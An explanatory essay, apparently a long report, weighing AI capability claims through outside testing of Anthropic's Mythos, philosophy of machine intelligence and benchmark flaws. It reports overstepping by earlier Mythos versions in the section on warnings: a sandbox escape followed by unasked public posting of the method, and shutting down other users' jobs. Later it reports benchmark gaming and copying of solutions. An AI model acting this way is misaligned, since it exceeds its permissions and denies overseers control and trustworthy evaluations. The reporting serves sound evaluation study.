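The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also examined Mythos in April. In a summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI called the model "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already improving rapidly. Anthropic called it a "step-change". However, Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that AISI found Mythos could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on well-defended networks.

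AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must complete many steps in sequence to reach a goal. A month later it tested a newer version of Mythos. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes the results, in which the model completed one range in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Because AISI gave the number of attempts, readers can see that the model could complete the second range but was far from reliable.

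Anthropic reported that outside testers found similar limits in an early version of Mythos. The model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that the testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulated industrial system, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The testers warned that their simulations lacked many of the defences that real networks have. They also noted that the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so a higher limit might have produced better results.

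Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had the most practical experience. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 security flaws that Mythos had identified, compared with 22 that Opus 4.6 had found for an earlier release. Critics were unimpressed, and Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that Mozilla's official advisory credited Claude with only three entries in the public catalogue of flaws. The two numbers need not conflict, because Mozilla often groups many internally discovered bugs under one entry. But the 271 includes flaws of every severity, and many may have been of little use to an attacker.

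Mozilla was Anthropic's partner, so it was not a disinterested judge, but its engineers had to read the reports and change the code, and imaginary flaws would have wasted their time. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that a few months earlier, AI-written bug reports to open-source projects were known mostly as "unwanted slop". The team now found the reports very good, though it credited other AI models as well as Mythos.

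Fodor also cites an independent analysis in which much smaller open models, which anyone can download and run, found many of the same flaws that Anthropic had publicised. If the analysis is right, Mythos was less exceptional than it seemed. How much less depends on what the analysts gave the small models and how often those models raised false alarms about sound code. Finding a flaw in a page of code that someone has already identified as suspicious is much easier than finding it among millions of lines. Writing an exploit is also harder than noticing a flaw, so a small model that only finds flaws doesn't match one that can exploit them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, says the company was most concerned that Mythos could turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks.

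Outside testing has supported Anthropic's claim that Mythos was a major advance on its own earlier models, but has undercut the impression that the model could break into almost anything.

### Critics have interests too

Critics of AI sell books, newsletters and talks, and anyone who has predicted for years that language models would stall has a reputation to protect. Some also state their hopes openly. In the December 2025 post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, Yarrow Bouchard hopes that a financial wreck far larger than the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX will prompt soul-searching among effective altruists. That hope is a reason to check Bouchard's claims about a bubble, but it isn't evidence that they are false.

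A commenter on Fodor's post accused him of scrutinising optimistic claims more rigorously than pessimistic ones, and asked what research would convince him that the excitement was reasonable. That is a fair question for any critic, because one who would call every release overhyped, whatever the model could do, gives readers as little information as a company that would praise every release. Fodor's criticism is more informative because he gives figures that others can look up and accepts that the models have improved significantly.

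### Warnings and withheld models

The same commenter replied more directly to the advertising theory, arguing that companies don't usually sell a product to businesses by saying it might be extremely dangerous, or by publishing long accounts of their own mistakes, including some that outsiders would have struggled to discover.

The system card for Mythos has plenty of such material. In one test, a simulated user told an earlier version of the model to escape from a sandbox and send the researcher a message. It did both, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. When a researcher asked an earlier version to stop one evaluation job, it took down similar jobs belonging to every other user. Anthropic admits that it didn't know how much risk these versions posed when it first let its own staff use them. It also says that Mythos "does not seem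 close to being able to substitute for Research Scientists", which a company would be unlikely to print if its only aim were to impress investors.

In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. He was mostly criticizing academics and journalists who accept a company's account of how powerful its technology is but call it terrible instead of wonderful. Other critics have since applied the idea to the companies' own warnings. Calling a model too dangerous to release also suggests to investors that it is very capable.

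OpenAI set a precedent with GPT-2 in February 2019, when it held back the full version for fear of misuse. Newspapers around the world covered the decision. OpenAI released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The company may have been sincere and sensibly cautious, but its warning made GPT-2 famous and was weak evidence that the model was dangerous.

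Vinsel's idea explains some of Anthropic's disclosures much better than others. The sandbox escape is both alarming and impressive, so a marketing department might tolerate or even welcome its disclosure. The accidental shutdown of colleagues' jobs only makes the model look careless. A theory that every disclosure is advertising has to explain both, and risks becoming one that no disclosure could count against.

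Actions that cost money are harder to dismiss than words. Wiblin argued that Anthropic was giving up perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars a year in revenue by not selling Mythos to everyone. Fodor notes that Wiblin gave no source for this estimate, and suggests another explanation, that the model wasn't ready and Anthropic was building excitement before selling shares to the public. AISI and Mozilla tested a working model, which is evidence against the idea that the announcement had little substance. But their tests don't rule out that Mythos was too expensive to offer widely, in which case holding it back would have cost Anthropic little.

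### Revenue and valuation

Defenders of the companies also point to their sales. Wiblin noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of December 2025 to $30 billion about three months later, and treated this as a fairly good proxy for how much more useful its models had become. Annualised revenue is projected from a short recent period, so Anthropic had not necessarily received $30 billion. Even so, one impressive video would not lead customers to triple their spending.

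Fodor answers that Anthropic, OpenAI and others subsidise usage heavily, so revenue doesn't measure economic value. He is partly right. If a task costs the company $3 to run and the customer pays $1, the sale shows that the customer expected at least $1 of benefit, but not whether they would have paid $3. Heavy subsidies would undermine the claim that AI is a profitable business, but they wouldn't show that the product is useless. Customers' expectations can also be wrong, particularly in their first few months with a product they have read a lot about. Renewals at full price would be much better evidence of value than first purchases at a discount.

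Audited accounts would help too, because they would separate money received from projections and show what the companies spend to earn it. A company can be sued over false statements in a prospectus for a public share sale, so figures in a prospectus would deserve more trust than unaudited annualised figures.

Valuations are weaker evidence of AI capabilities than revenue is. A valuation is the price investors put on a company's future profits, and they base it partly on what the company has told them its models can do. A high valuation therefore can't settle whether the company exaggerated to impress investors.

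## What behaviour can show about mechanism

Even if a company described its model honestly and outsiders confirmed every result, nobody would still know how the model arrives at its answers. Long before language models existed, philosophers were arguing about whether one can tell this from the answers alone, and many current arguments about ChatGPT are decades old.

Someone who watches a machine do algebra well may credit it with ability, understanding or consciousness. It has the ability if it reliably gets algebra right. As most critics use the word, it understands algebra if it gets the right answers because something inside it tracks what the symbols stand for and why each step is valid. Consciousness means having experiences. A page of correct algebra is hardly evidence either way about whether a machine is conscious, and the dispute about hype doesn't depend on the answer.

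### The case for judging by behaviour

In his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected people to object that a machine might win without thinking. He answered that nobody can observe other people's thoughts either, so people follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks". The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, points out that Turing's paper hardly uses the word "intelligence" after its title, so it is a doubtful source for a definition of intelligence.

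In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen and three other San Diego academics define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can, across many domains and with real skill in each. They write that people judging one another's intelligence "do not attempt to peer inside their heads", but infer it from conversation and problem-solving. In their view, no single test settles whether a system is intelligent, but evidence accumulates.

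Johnson describes three tiers of such evidence. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, the expert tier, requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues think that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would be unfair because hardly any humans reach it.

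The argument therefore has three premises: behaviour is enough to establish intelligence in people, machines deserve the same standard, and current models meet it. The third premise is weakest for the first tier. Johnson mentions an experiment in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they took the actual humans for humans. The model had presumably hit on whatever the judges were looking for. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* complains that the AI industry has turned the old philosophical question into a design brief and uses language "to forge the evidence". That is fair about conversation but much less fair about the expert tier, because a program can't get olympiad problems right just by sounding like a mathematician.

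Critics have also attacked the definition. The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects that it is circular if "cognitive" means "requiring intelligence". He also finds it too broad, like defining gold as a yellow metal, which would include fool's gold. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, points out that the authors define general intelligence by what humans can do, but accuse people of favouring humans if they think it requires a body. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the comment, calls human-level intelligence a mixed collection of abilities, so AI has it in one sense but not in another. These objections weaken the headline claim more than the reasoning, because someone could make the same argument about a single ability, such as proving theorems, without mentioning general intelligence.

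The "stochastic parrot" objection is testable, because a system that only recombines patterns from its training data should fail on really new problems. Chen and colleagues reply that current models do solve new problems, and that critics who demand revolutionary discoveries are holding models to a higher standard than they would hold a person.

Some critics put the parrot objection statistically, saying that models interpolate between the examples they have seen but can't extrapolate beyond them. One commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* takes this view, though he adds that most of what people do, even in science, is interpolation too. Another commenter replies that the distinction breaks down when data have many dimensions. Suppose interpolation means dealing with a case that falls within the range of earlier ones. If a researcher has measured the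 heights of 100 people, there is a 98 per cent chance (99/101) that the next person will be neither the tallest nor the shortest so far. If she has measured 100 unrelated features of each person, the chance that the next one falls within the range on all of them is (99/101)¹⁰⁰, or about 14 per cent. With 1,000 features it is about two in a billion. The vectors inside a language model can contain thousands of numbers. Those numbers aren't unrelated, so these figures don't carry over exactly, but by this measure nearly every new paragraph would count as extrapolation. A model may still be relying on something shallow, but calling it "interpolation" doesn't identify what that is.

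### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block set out to show that no behaviour is enough to establish intelligence. He first strengthened Turing's test by removing the judge, since the result depends on how gullible the judge is, and ELIZA had fooled people with about 200 lines of code. He instead defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks, including remarks that nobody happens to make. He then imagined a machine that has this capacity but is not intelligent.

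An hour of typing can produce only so many characters, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite. In Block's thought experiment, programmers write out and store every such conversation in which the machine's side is sensible. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and it continues like this until the hour is up. Its replies are sensible because the programmers judged them to be, but the machine only searches a list, and Block said it had the intelligence of a toaster.

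If Block is right, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation even though only one is intelligent. He still allowed that a mind could work differently from a human one. He imagined Martians who trade with people, write for human journals and make films people enjoy, but who turn out to have very different psychological mechanisms. Calling them unintelligent for that reason, he argued, would be "crude human chauvinism". *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. That would keep behaviour as the standard for intelligence, but the standard would have to require more than a sensible answer to every possible remark, and even that is more than anyone could test.

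The computer scientist Stuart Shieber replies, more practically, that nobody could ever meet such a machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a typical size for a language model, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible exchanges of just 100 tokens, or about 75 words. That is roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ exchanges, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of these exchanges are gibberish, but even if each token had only ten sensible successors, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ exchanges, and every atom would have to store 10²⁰ of them. A program that keeps up a long and unforeseen conversation must therefore be working out its answers in a far more compact way.

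The arithmetic rules out pure look-up, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts. The rule "if the sentence contains *father*, ask about the family" takes up one line and applies to more sentences than there are atoms in the observable universe. Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do sums, followed a roughly similar rule based on his questioner's movements. A language model can store an enormous number of better rules.

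The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who commented on both blogs, thinks the size of the table is irrelevant because Block's example is about what intelligence is. He argues that if an unintelligent system could in principle produce the right behaviour, intelligence can't consist of behaviour. That leaves open how small such a system could be, and Maudlin thinks language models have settled the question, because they are unintelligent, mostly produce good output and are much smaller than the table.

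Maudlin is right about the definition, but his addition assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny. Anyone who wants to know what a particular program is doing also has good reason to care that one of the candidate mechanisms would be too large to fit in the universe.

### The Chinese room and the octopus

In 1980 John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rule book, written in English, for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By matching shapes according to the rules, he produces answers that satisfy a native speaker, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing he lacks. His premises are that programs work only on the form of symbols (syntax), that understanding requires a grasp of their meaning (semantics),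 and that syntax alone is not enough for semantics. The argument doesn't need a table, and the rule book can be as compact and ingenious as anyone likes, so Shieber's arithmetic doesn't affect it.

The usual reply is that Searle is only one component, and nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese. The claim is that the whole system of man, book and notes understands it. Searle answered that he could memorise the book, do everything in his head and still not understand a word. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain a system that understands Chinese, although he doesn't. Searle found this absurd, but they think it is what we should expect when a person runs a program by hand. The two sides now disagree about the third premise itself, so Searle can't use it to win the argument.

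Feser applies the same premise to current models. He argues that more data and better algorithms only produce a more convincing simulation, just as a stage magician who improves his tricks gets no closer to real magic. He therefore rejects the idea that we should use evidence to decide between intelligence and mimicry, because he thinks the methods already show it is mimicry. But neurons also respond to the physical properties of signals, such as voltages and chemicals, and not to their meanings. By the same premise, people couldn't understand anything either, unless they have something besides a brain to understand with. Feser, who wrote *Immortal Souls*, can accept that they do, but critics with a more scientific outlook who use his argument usually can't.

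A reader of Feser's blog asked whether there is anything specific that computers will never do because they lack intelligence. If there isn't, the argument that they lack intelligence is only about understanding and doesn't affect whether a model can do what its maker claims.

The octopus story, which Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller published in 2020, does make a prediction. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages along an underwater telegraph cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages without ever seeing the islands. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander meets an angry bear and asks how to fend it off with only some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what "bear" or "stick" refers to. Bender and Koller's premises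 are that meaning connects words with something outside language, and that a system with access only to words can't learn the connection.

The writer Stephen Downes calls the story a version of the Chinese room and says it begs the question. If human thought also happens in a neural network, people have no separate place in their heads where meanings are kept.

The octopus story has turned out to be a poor prediction of what language models can do. A current chatbot gives sensible advice about bears and sticks. The octopus overheard only two people's messages, whereas a language model trains on a large share of everything published about bears, and that much text evidently contains a lot of usable information about the world. Many models now train on images as well as text. The story can still be defended as a claim about understanding, because Bender can say that the islander supplies the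 meaning of the advice, but then no advice, however good, could count as evidence against the claim.

### Knowing how the machine was made

Maudlin has a better argument than the look-up table. When a person answers a hard question well, the listener also knows that the answer came from a human brain without help from a phone, and knows from experience what it takes to produce such an answer. With a machine, the listener knows that a large team of engineers built it. Maudlin compares this to shopping for fruit. A shopper can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not if they know that many people have spent a long time making things that look like apples. Being more careful in that case is "properly accounting for all available information", not bias.

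This weakens the second premise of the *Nature* argument, since applying the same standard to machines can't mean ignoring what people know about them. But it only justifies caution. Another commenter asked Maudlin whether any results could convince him, on their own, that a system is intelligent, and he said, "No, of course not." The fruit example doesn't support that answer, because if the pips grow into apple trees, the shopper should accept that the apple is real, whatever he suspected in the shop.

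Alfredo Vannacci's letter (2026) in *AI and the human mind*, which *Nature* published in reply to the comment, goes further. Vannacci argues that the human mind is a black box, and that people have no explanation of intelligent human behaviour that leaves out intelligence. Language models are not a black box, in Vannacci's view, because their operating principle is known to be "statistical optimization of token prediction". Vannacci considers that principle sufficient to explain what the models do, without adding understanding or intelligence.

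Vannacci's phrase describes how the training program scores a model, not what the model learned to do to score well. A network trained to predict what follows "27 + 58 =" can lower its penalty by storing the sums it has seen or by learning to add and carry, and the penalty formula is the same either way. The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that a network relying on a giant table of sums would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't deal with new ones, whereas a network with a general algorithm would be, even if no human adds that way. They also cite research that found memorised answers and a general method side by side in one small network. Knowing only the training objective doesn't tell us which of these a model has, just as knowing that natural selection favours reproduction doesn't tell a biologist how brains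 do arithmetic.

Nor is token prediction the whole of the training. In mathematics and programming, developers also reward models for correct answers.

Vannacci accepts that machines might one day be intelligent, but wants evidence that a system's behaviour "cannot be fully accounted for by its known generative mechanism alone". If the mechanism means the computation, no machine could ever meet this standard, because computation accounts for everything a computer does, however intelligent it is. Neurons presumably account for everything people do, and nobody takes that as evidence that people lack intelligence.

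In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite a 1964 psychology experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then do the same with new photographs. The three critics say that this doesn't imply abstraction or flexible reasoning, and that similar behaviour in general "provides no insight" into whether the process behind it supports things like judgment and error correction. They also cite a study in which language models and people rated how reliable news sources were. The final ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident answers.

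Behaviour revealed something about mechanism even in their own examples, so "no insight" is too strong. The pigeons' responses to new photographs showed that they had not simply memorised each picture. In the news study, the researchers found the difference between people and models by looking at more behaviour, in cases where careful judgment and plausible guessing would lead to different answers.

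### The inference as odds

Suppose there are two explanations of why a model passes a test. It may have a general method, which would work on the whole range of problems the test is supposed to represent. Or it may have a shortcut, which works only because of incidental features of these particular questions. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, says how much a pass should change an observer's mind:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass given a general method) ÷ P(pass given a shortcut)

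Suppose the observer starts out doubtful and puts the odds of a general method at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. This figure and the others here are invented.

| Test | P(pass), general method | P(pass), shortcut | Ratio | Odds after a pass | Probability of a general method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3 to 8 | 27% |
| Unfamiliar questions | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

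Even a model with a general method is less likely to pass the unfamiliar test than a familiar one. But a pass is much better evidence of a general method, because a model using a shortcut would rarely pass. A high score is weak evidence unless the observer also knows how well a model without the ability would have scored.

Maudlin's fruit example bears on the starting odds. An observer who is very suspicious of machines built to imitate people might start at odds of 1 to 99, while another might start at even odds. A pass on the unfamiliar test should multiply both observers' odds by eight, which would bring the first to a probability of about 7 per cent and the second to 89 per cent. They can both reason correctly and still disagree for a long time. Block's table would pass every test, so no result could count against the hypothesis that a machine is such a table. An observer can dismiss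 that hypothesis only because nobody could build one.

The formula also shows a problem with Searle's view of understanding, which allows that a system without understanding could perfectly imitate one that has it. The two systems would pass every test equally often, so the ratio would always be 1 and no result would change the odds. A model's silly mistakes would therefore not be evidence that it lacks understanding in this sense, although critics who use the word this way often cite them as evidence.

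Chen and colleagues' argument relies on evidence accumulating across tests, which happens only if the tests are independent. If they are, ten passes on familiar tests, each multiplying the odds by 1.5, would together multiply them by about 58 and raise the doubtful observer's probability from 20 per cent to about 94 per cent. But the model might pass all ten using the same shortcut. For example, if a model's training data includes old exam papers and it passes the first exam from memory, it will probably pass the others from memory too, so the nine further passes add very little evidence.

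The chance that a model would pass by using a shortcut is the hardest number to estimate. People can consider only the shortcuts they think of, and they tend to call a problem new if it is new to them. The "unsolved" Erdős problems of October 2025 seemed very unfamiliar, but their solutions turned out to be in the literature already. The two explanations can also both be true, because a network may have a general method and still answer some questions from memory.

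### Success and failure can both mislead

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, their underlying knowledge of a language, from their performance, what they do with that knowledge on a given occasion. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim". In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argues that people who compare humans with machines have neglected this distinction. Millière and Rathkopf avoid assuming that machines can know things by defining competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions. They say that researchers who study language models worry nearly all the time about models that succeed without competence, like a student who cheats, and hardly ever about models that fail despite having it,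 like a student who panics.

Poor performance can hide knowledge. In psychologists' experiments, infants stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface, because they expect things to fall. They drop their toys because they can't control their hands very well, not because they know nothing about gravity.

A model can fail a test even when it has the ability being tested. One way to test a model's grammar is to show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which sentence is better. Another is to check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability to. Millière and Rathkopf report that the second method often gives better results. The first also tests whether the model can talk about grammar. They also describe an experimental model that had to fill a gap in a sentence about glow sticks and jars. It chose the wrong word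 when it could run only a few internal steps, but the right one when it could run more.

Sometimes a test gives humans an advantage over models. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback that the models had not. When the psychologist Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

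Firestone describes a case in which researchers tested people under a machine's constraints. An image-recognition program had labelled a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". The program had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not answer that the picture showed nothing in particular. When people had to choose from some of the same labels, they agreed with the program more often than chance would predict, so its mistake may not show that it processes images in a completely different way from humans.

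The odds formula also works for failures. If the model in the table had failed the unfamiliar test, the probability that it used a general method would have dropped from 20 per cent to about 5. But if the test's format would make even a model with a general method fail 70 per cent of the time, a failure would lower the probability only to about 16 per cent and would hardly be worth reporting.

A model's defenders can abuse this reasoning by finding an excuse for every mistake. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the opposite habit in tests of grammar, where critics expect a model to be nearly perfect before crediting it with human-like competence, and overlook the errors that humans make. Both habits are easier to correct when people treat an excuse as a prediction. If the question format caused the mistakes, the model should do well when the format changes.

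Firestone gives chimpanzees and language as an example of an excuse that failed. Chimpanzees who grow up around people don't learn to speak, but that may only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among humans and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Signing doesn't require a human voice, so his failure was much better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their failure to speak.

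## Benchmark scores and how they go wrong

A benchmark score depends on a series of choices. Someone decides which ability to test, picks a task that calls for it, collects questions and writes a rule for marking the answers. Someone else runs a model in a particular harness and decides whether to publish the result. A company or a journalist then turns the number into a claim about the model. An error at any of these steps can make the model look better or worse than it is.

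GSM8K is a widely used set of school arithmetic word problems. A program marks an answer right if it exactly matches the stored one. If a model scores 95 per cent, different readers might conclude that it can do school arithmetic, that it can do mathematics, or that it can reason. The score supports the claim about arithmetic much better than the claim about reasoning.

### From an ability to a set of questions

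Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers study traits such as personality that they can't observe directly. When Narayanan says that a lawyer's job isn't to answer exam questions, he is questioning the construct validity of the bar exam as a test of whether a machine can practise law.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. The researchers filtered 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword, then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones. 29 experts checked the rest and answered a standard set of questions about each benchmark they kept.

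About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53 per cent of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

At least 27 per cent of the benchmarks used some questions chosen for convenience, which can unintentionally bias a test. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam. Students sit it without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how it would do with large, awkward numbers, which are harder for language models.

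Only 16 per cent of the papers used a margin of error or a statistical test to compare results. On a test of 500 questions, a score of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, if the questions are a random sample of those the test could have included. Comparing two models question by question narrows the margin, but a lead of a point or two on a test of this size can easily be luck.

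The review has its own weaknesses. When two experts read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and these often feature in product launches. Still, the gaps it found are so common that they would remain even if the experts had misjudged many papers.

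A benchmark can also measure a real ability that isn't the one in its name. BBQ is a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reads carelessly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that the models' rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. So when a company reports a higher BBQ accuracy score, its model may have become better at reasoning without becoming less biased.

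Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, and are wary only when people treat the result as evidence of "logical reasoning". But they think GSM8K scores have probably risen over time partly because models were trained on the questions.

### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data. It can happen without any intention to cheat, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet and people post benchmarks there. A simple formula gives its effect on a score:

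observed score = *c*·*m* + (1 − *c*)·*a*

Here *c* is the share of questions that the model saw in training, *m* is its success rate on those, and *a* is its success rate on new questions, which is what the test is supposed to measure. If a model has seen 30 per cent of the questions and gets 95 per cent of those right, but only half of the new ones, its score is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 63.5 per cent. The model would outscore one that had seen none of the questions and got 60 per cent of them right.

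The score is too high by *c*(*m* − *a*), or 13.5 points in this example. A model that gets 90 per cent of new questions right would gain only 1.5 points from the same exposure. Contamination therefore raises the scores of weak models most and makes the differences between models look smaller than they are.

People outside the company usually don't know *c*. Researchers with access to the training data can search it for the test questions, but a search for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations. Some benchmark authors put a canary string in their files, a unique sequence of characters that developers can use to filter the files out of the training data. This filtering misses copies of the questions that leave out the string.

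Researchers can also write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Scores fell significantly when researchers tried this with GSM8K. If the new questions are exactly as hard as the old ones, the drop equals *c*(*m* − *a*), but researchers can't work out *c* and *m* − *a* separately from the drop alone. A drop of 13.5 points would also appear if the model had seen 90 per cent of the questions and got only 65 per cent of those right.

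Another method is to get the model to recite the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company did this with a popular programming benchmark, whose 500 tasks come from real problems reported and later fixed in open-source software. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, its tests and the human programmer's solution, then gave it 15 turns to get the same information out of three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID number, produced details of the problem and the solution word for word. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code.

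A model is very unlikely to guess a stranger's comment word for word, so if it recites one, that is strong evidence that it has seen the material. Failing to recite it is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't, because a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it. GPT-5's questions might also have revealed the answer, so OpenAI had another model check the worst cases for leaks. OpenAI didn't report how often its method misses contamination or finds it where there is none, and it gave examples without estimating *c*. To measure the method's accuracy, a developer would have to train a model on a known set of test questions and count how many the method detected.

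### Tasks that reject right answers

The same OpenAI report found a fault in SWE-bench Verified that lowers scores. The benchmark gives a model a description of a problem and the code from before the repair. The model writes a change, and hidden tests check whether it fixes the problem without breaking anything else. Human programmers mostly wrote these tests to check their own solution, so the tests can reject other correct solutions.

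OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3, one of its earlier models, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4 per cent had serious faults. In one, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentioned that name, so a model could write a correct solution and fail because it had named the function something else. In another, the original programmer had fixed three problems and the tests checked all three, but the description mentioned only one.

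The 59.4 per cent applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, and it amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside information, a perfect programmer would score 83.6 per cent. The best models had reached 80.9 per cent by then, so they had almost no room left to show improvement.

However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is worth 6.2 points on the whole benchmark. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's chain of thought mentioned the parameter and the approximate software version that introduced it, so its training data apparently included the project's history. Contamination offset some of the points lost to faulty tests, and readers can't tell from the final score how large each effect was.

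OpenAI told developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew that advice in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents working with a human researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while engineers working separately counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4 per cent of tasks.

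The best reported pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3 per cent, or about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the passes must have been on broken tasks. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, that minimum rises to 105. Some of those passes may have been good work on vaguely described tasks, but others may have been incomplete solutions, lucky guesses or copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

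OpenAI has a stake in these audits, since a company whose scores have stopped rising might want to blame the test. But it published examples that programmers can check, and some reflect badly on its own model. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole benchmark and puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent. This is compatible with OpenAI's higher figure, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

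### Points without the ability

A model can also score well without doing the task. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes how researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, got full marks on several benchmarks for AI agents without solving a single task, by exploiting weaknesses in the software that ran and scored the tests. A perfect score on those benchmarks is therefore possible without any ability to do the tasks. This doesn't show that models reached their published scores this way, and checking a particular score would require looking at what the model did.

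Benchmark scores can mislead even when the software has no faults. In another 2026 study, models answered questions about X-rays without seeing the images. This is possible because a question can give away a lot. If a test asks where the fracture is, there is probably a fracture, and some bones break much more often than others. Testers can account for this by also running the test without the images and publishing that score. If a model gets 60 per cent without the images and 65 per cent with them, the images have added only five points.

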